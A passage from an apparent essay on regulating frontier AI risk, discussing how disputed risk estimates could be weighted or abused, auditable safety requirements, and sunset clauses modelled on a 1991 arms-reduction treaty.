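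Critics can also object that a government can't regulate a risk nobody can measure. This is a serious problem for a risk cap. Suppose one assessor puts a company's monthly risk at 0.1% and another puts it at 3%. Their average is 1.55%, so a 1% cap would require the company to slow down. Giving the first assessor three-quarters of the weight lowers the average to about 0.8%, and the company can carry on. Companies would lobby over the weights, and a government could use them to punish a company it disliked.

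Minimum shares and lags are harder to abuse because auditors can check them against records. Someone still has to guess how strict these requirements should be, but letting development continue at full speed also depends on a guess about the risk, which the companies currently make. Lifland accepts that disputed judgements are unavoidable but would rather have the government make them.

Finally, rules can outlast the danger they address. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers when countries should end an agreement. Its closest model is the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. That treaty was set to expire after 15 years unless the parties extended it. A law on AI could expire after a few years unless legislators renewed it.

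An agreement could end after a period without AI accidents, but that period by itself would be poor evidence that AI had become safe, because the limits could also be what kept accidents rare. Controlled tests of whether stronger models behave well would be better evidence. Governments would also need to lift the limits gradually, so that companies couldn't suddenly use all the chips they had accumulated for research.
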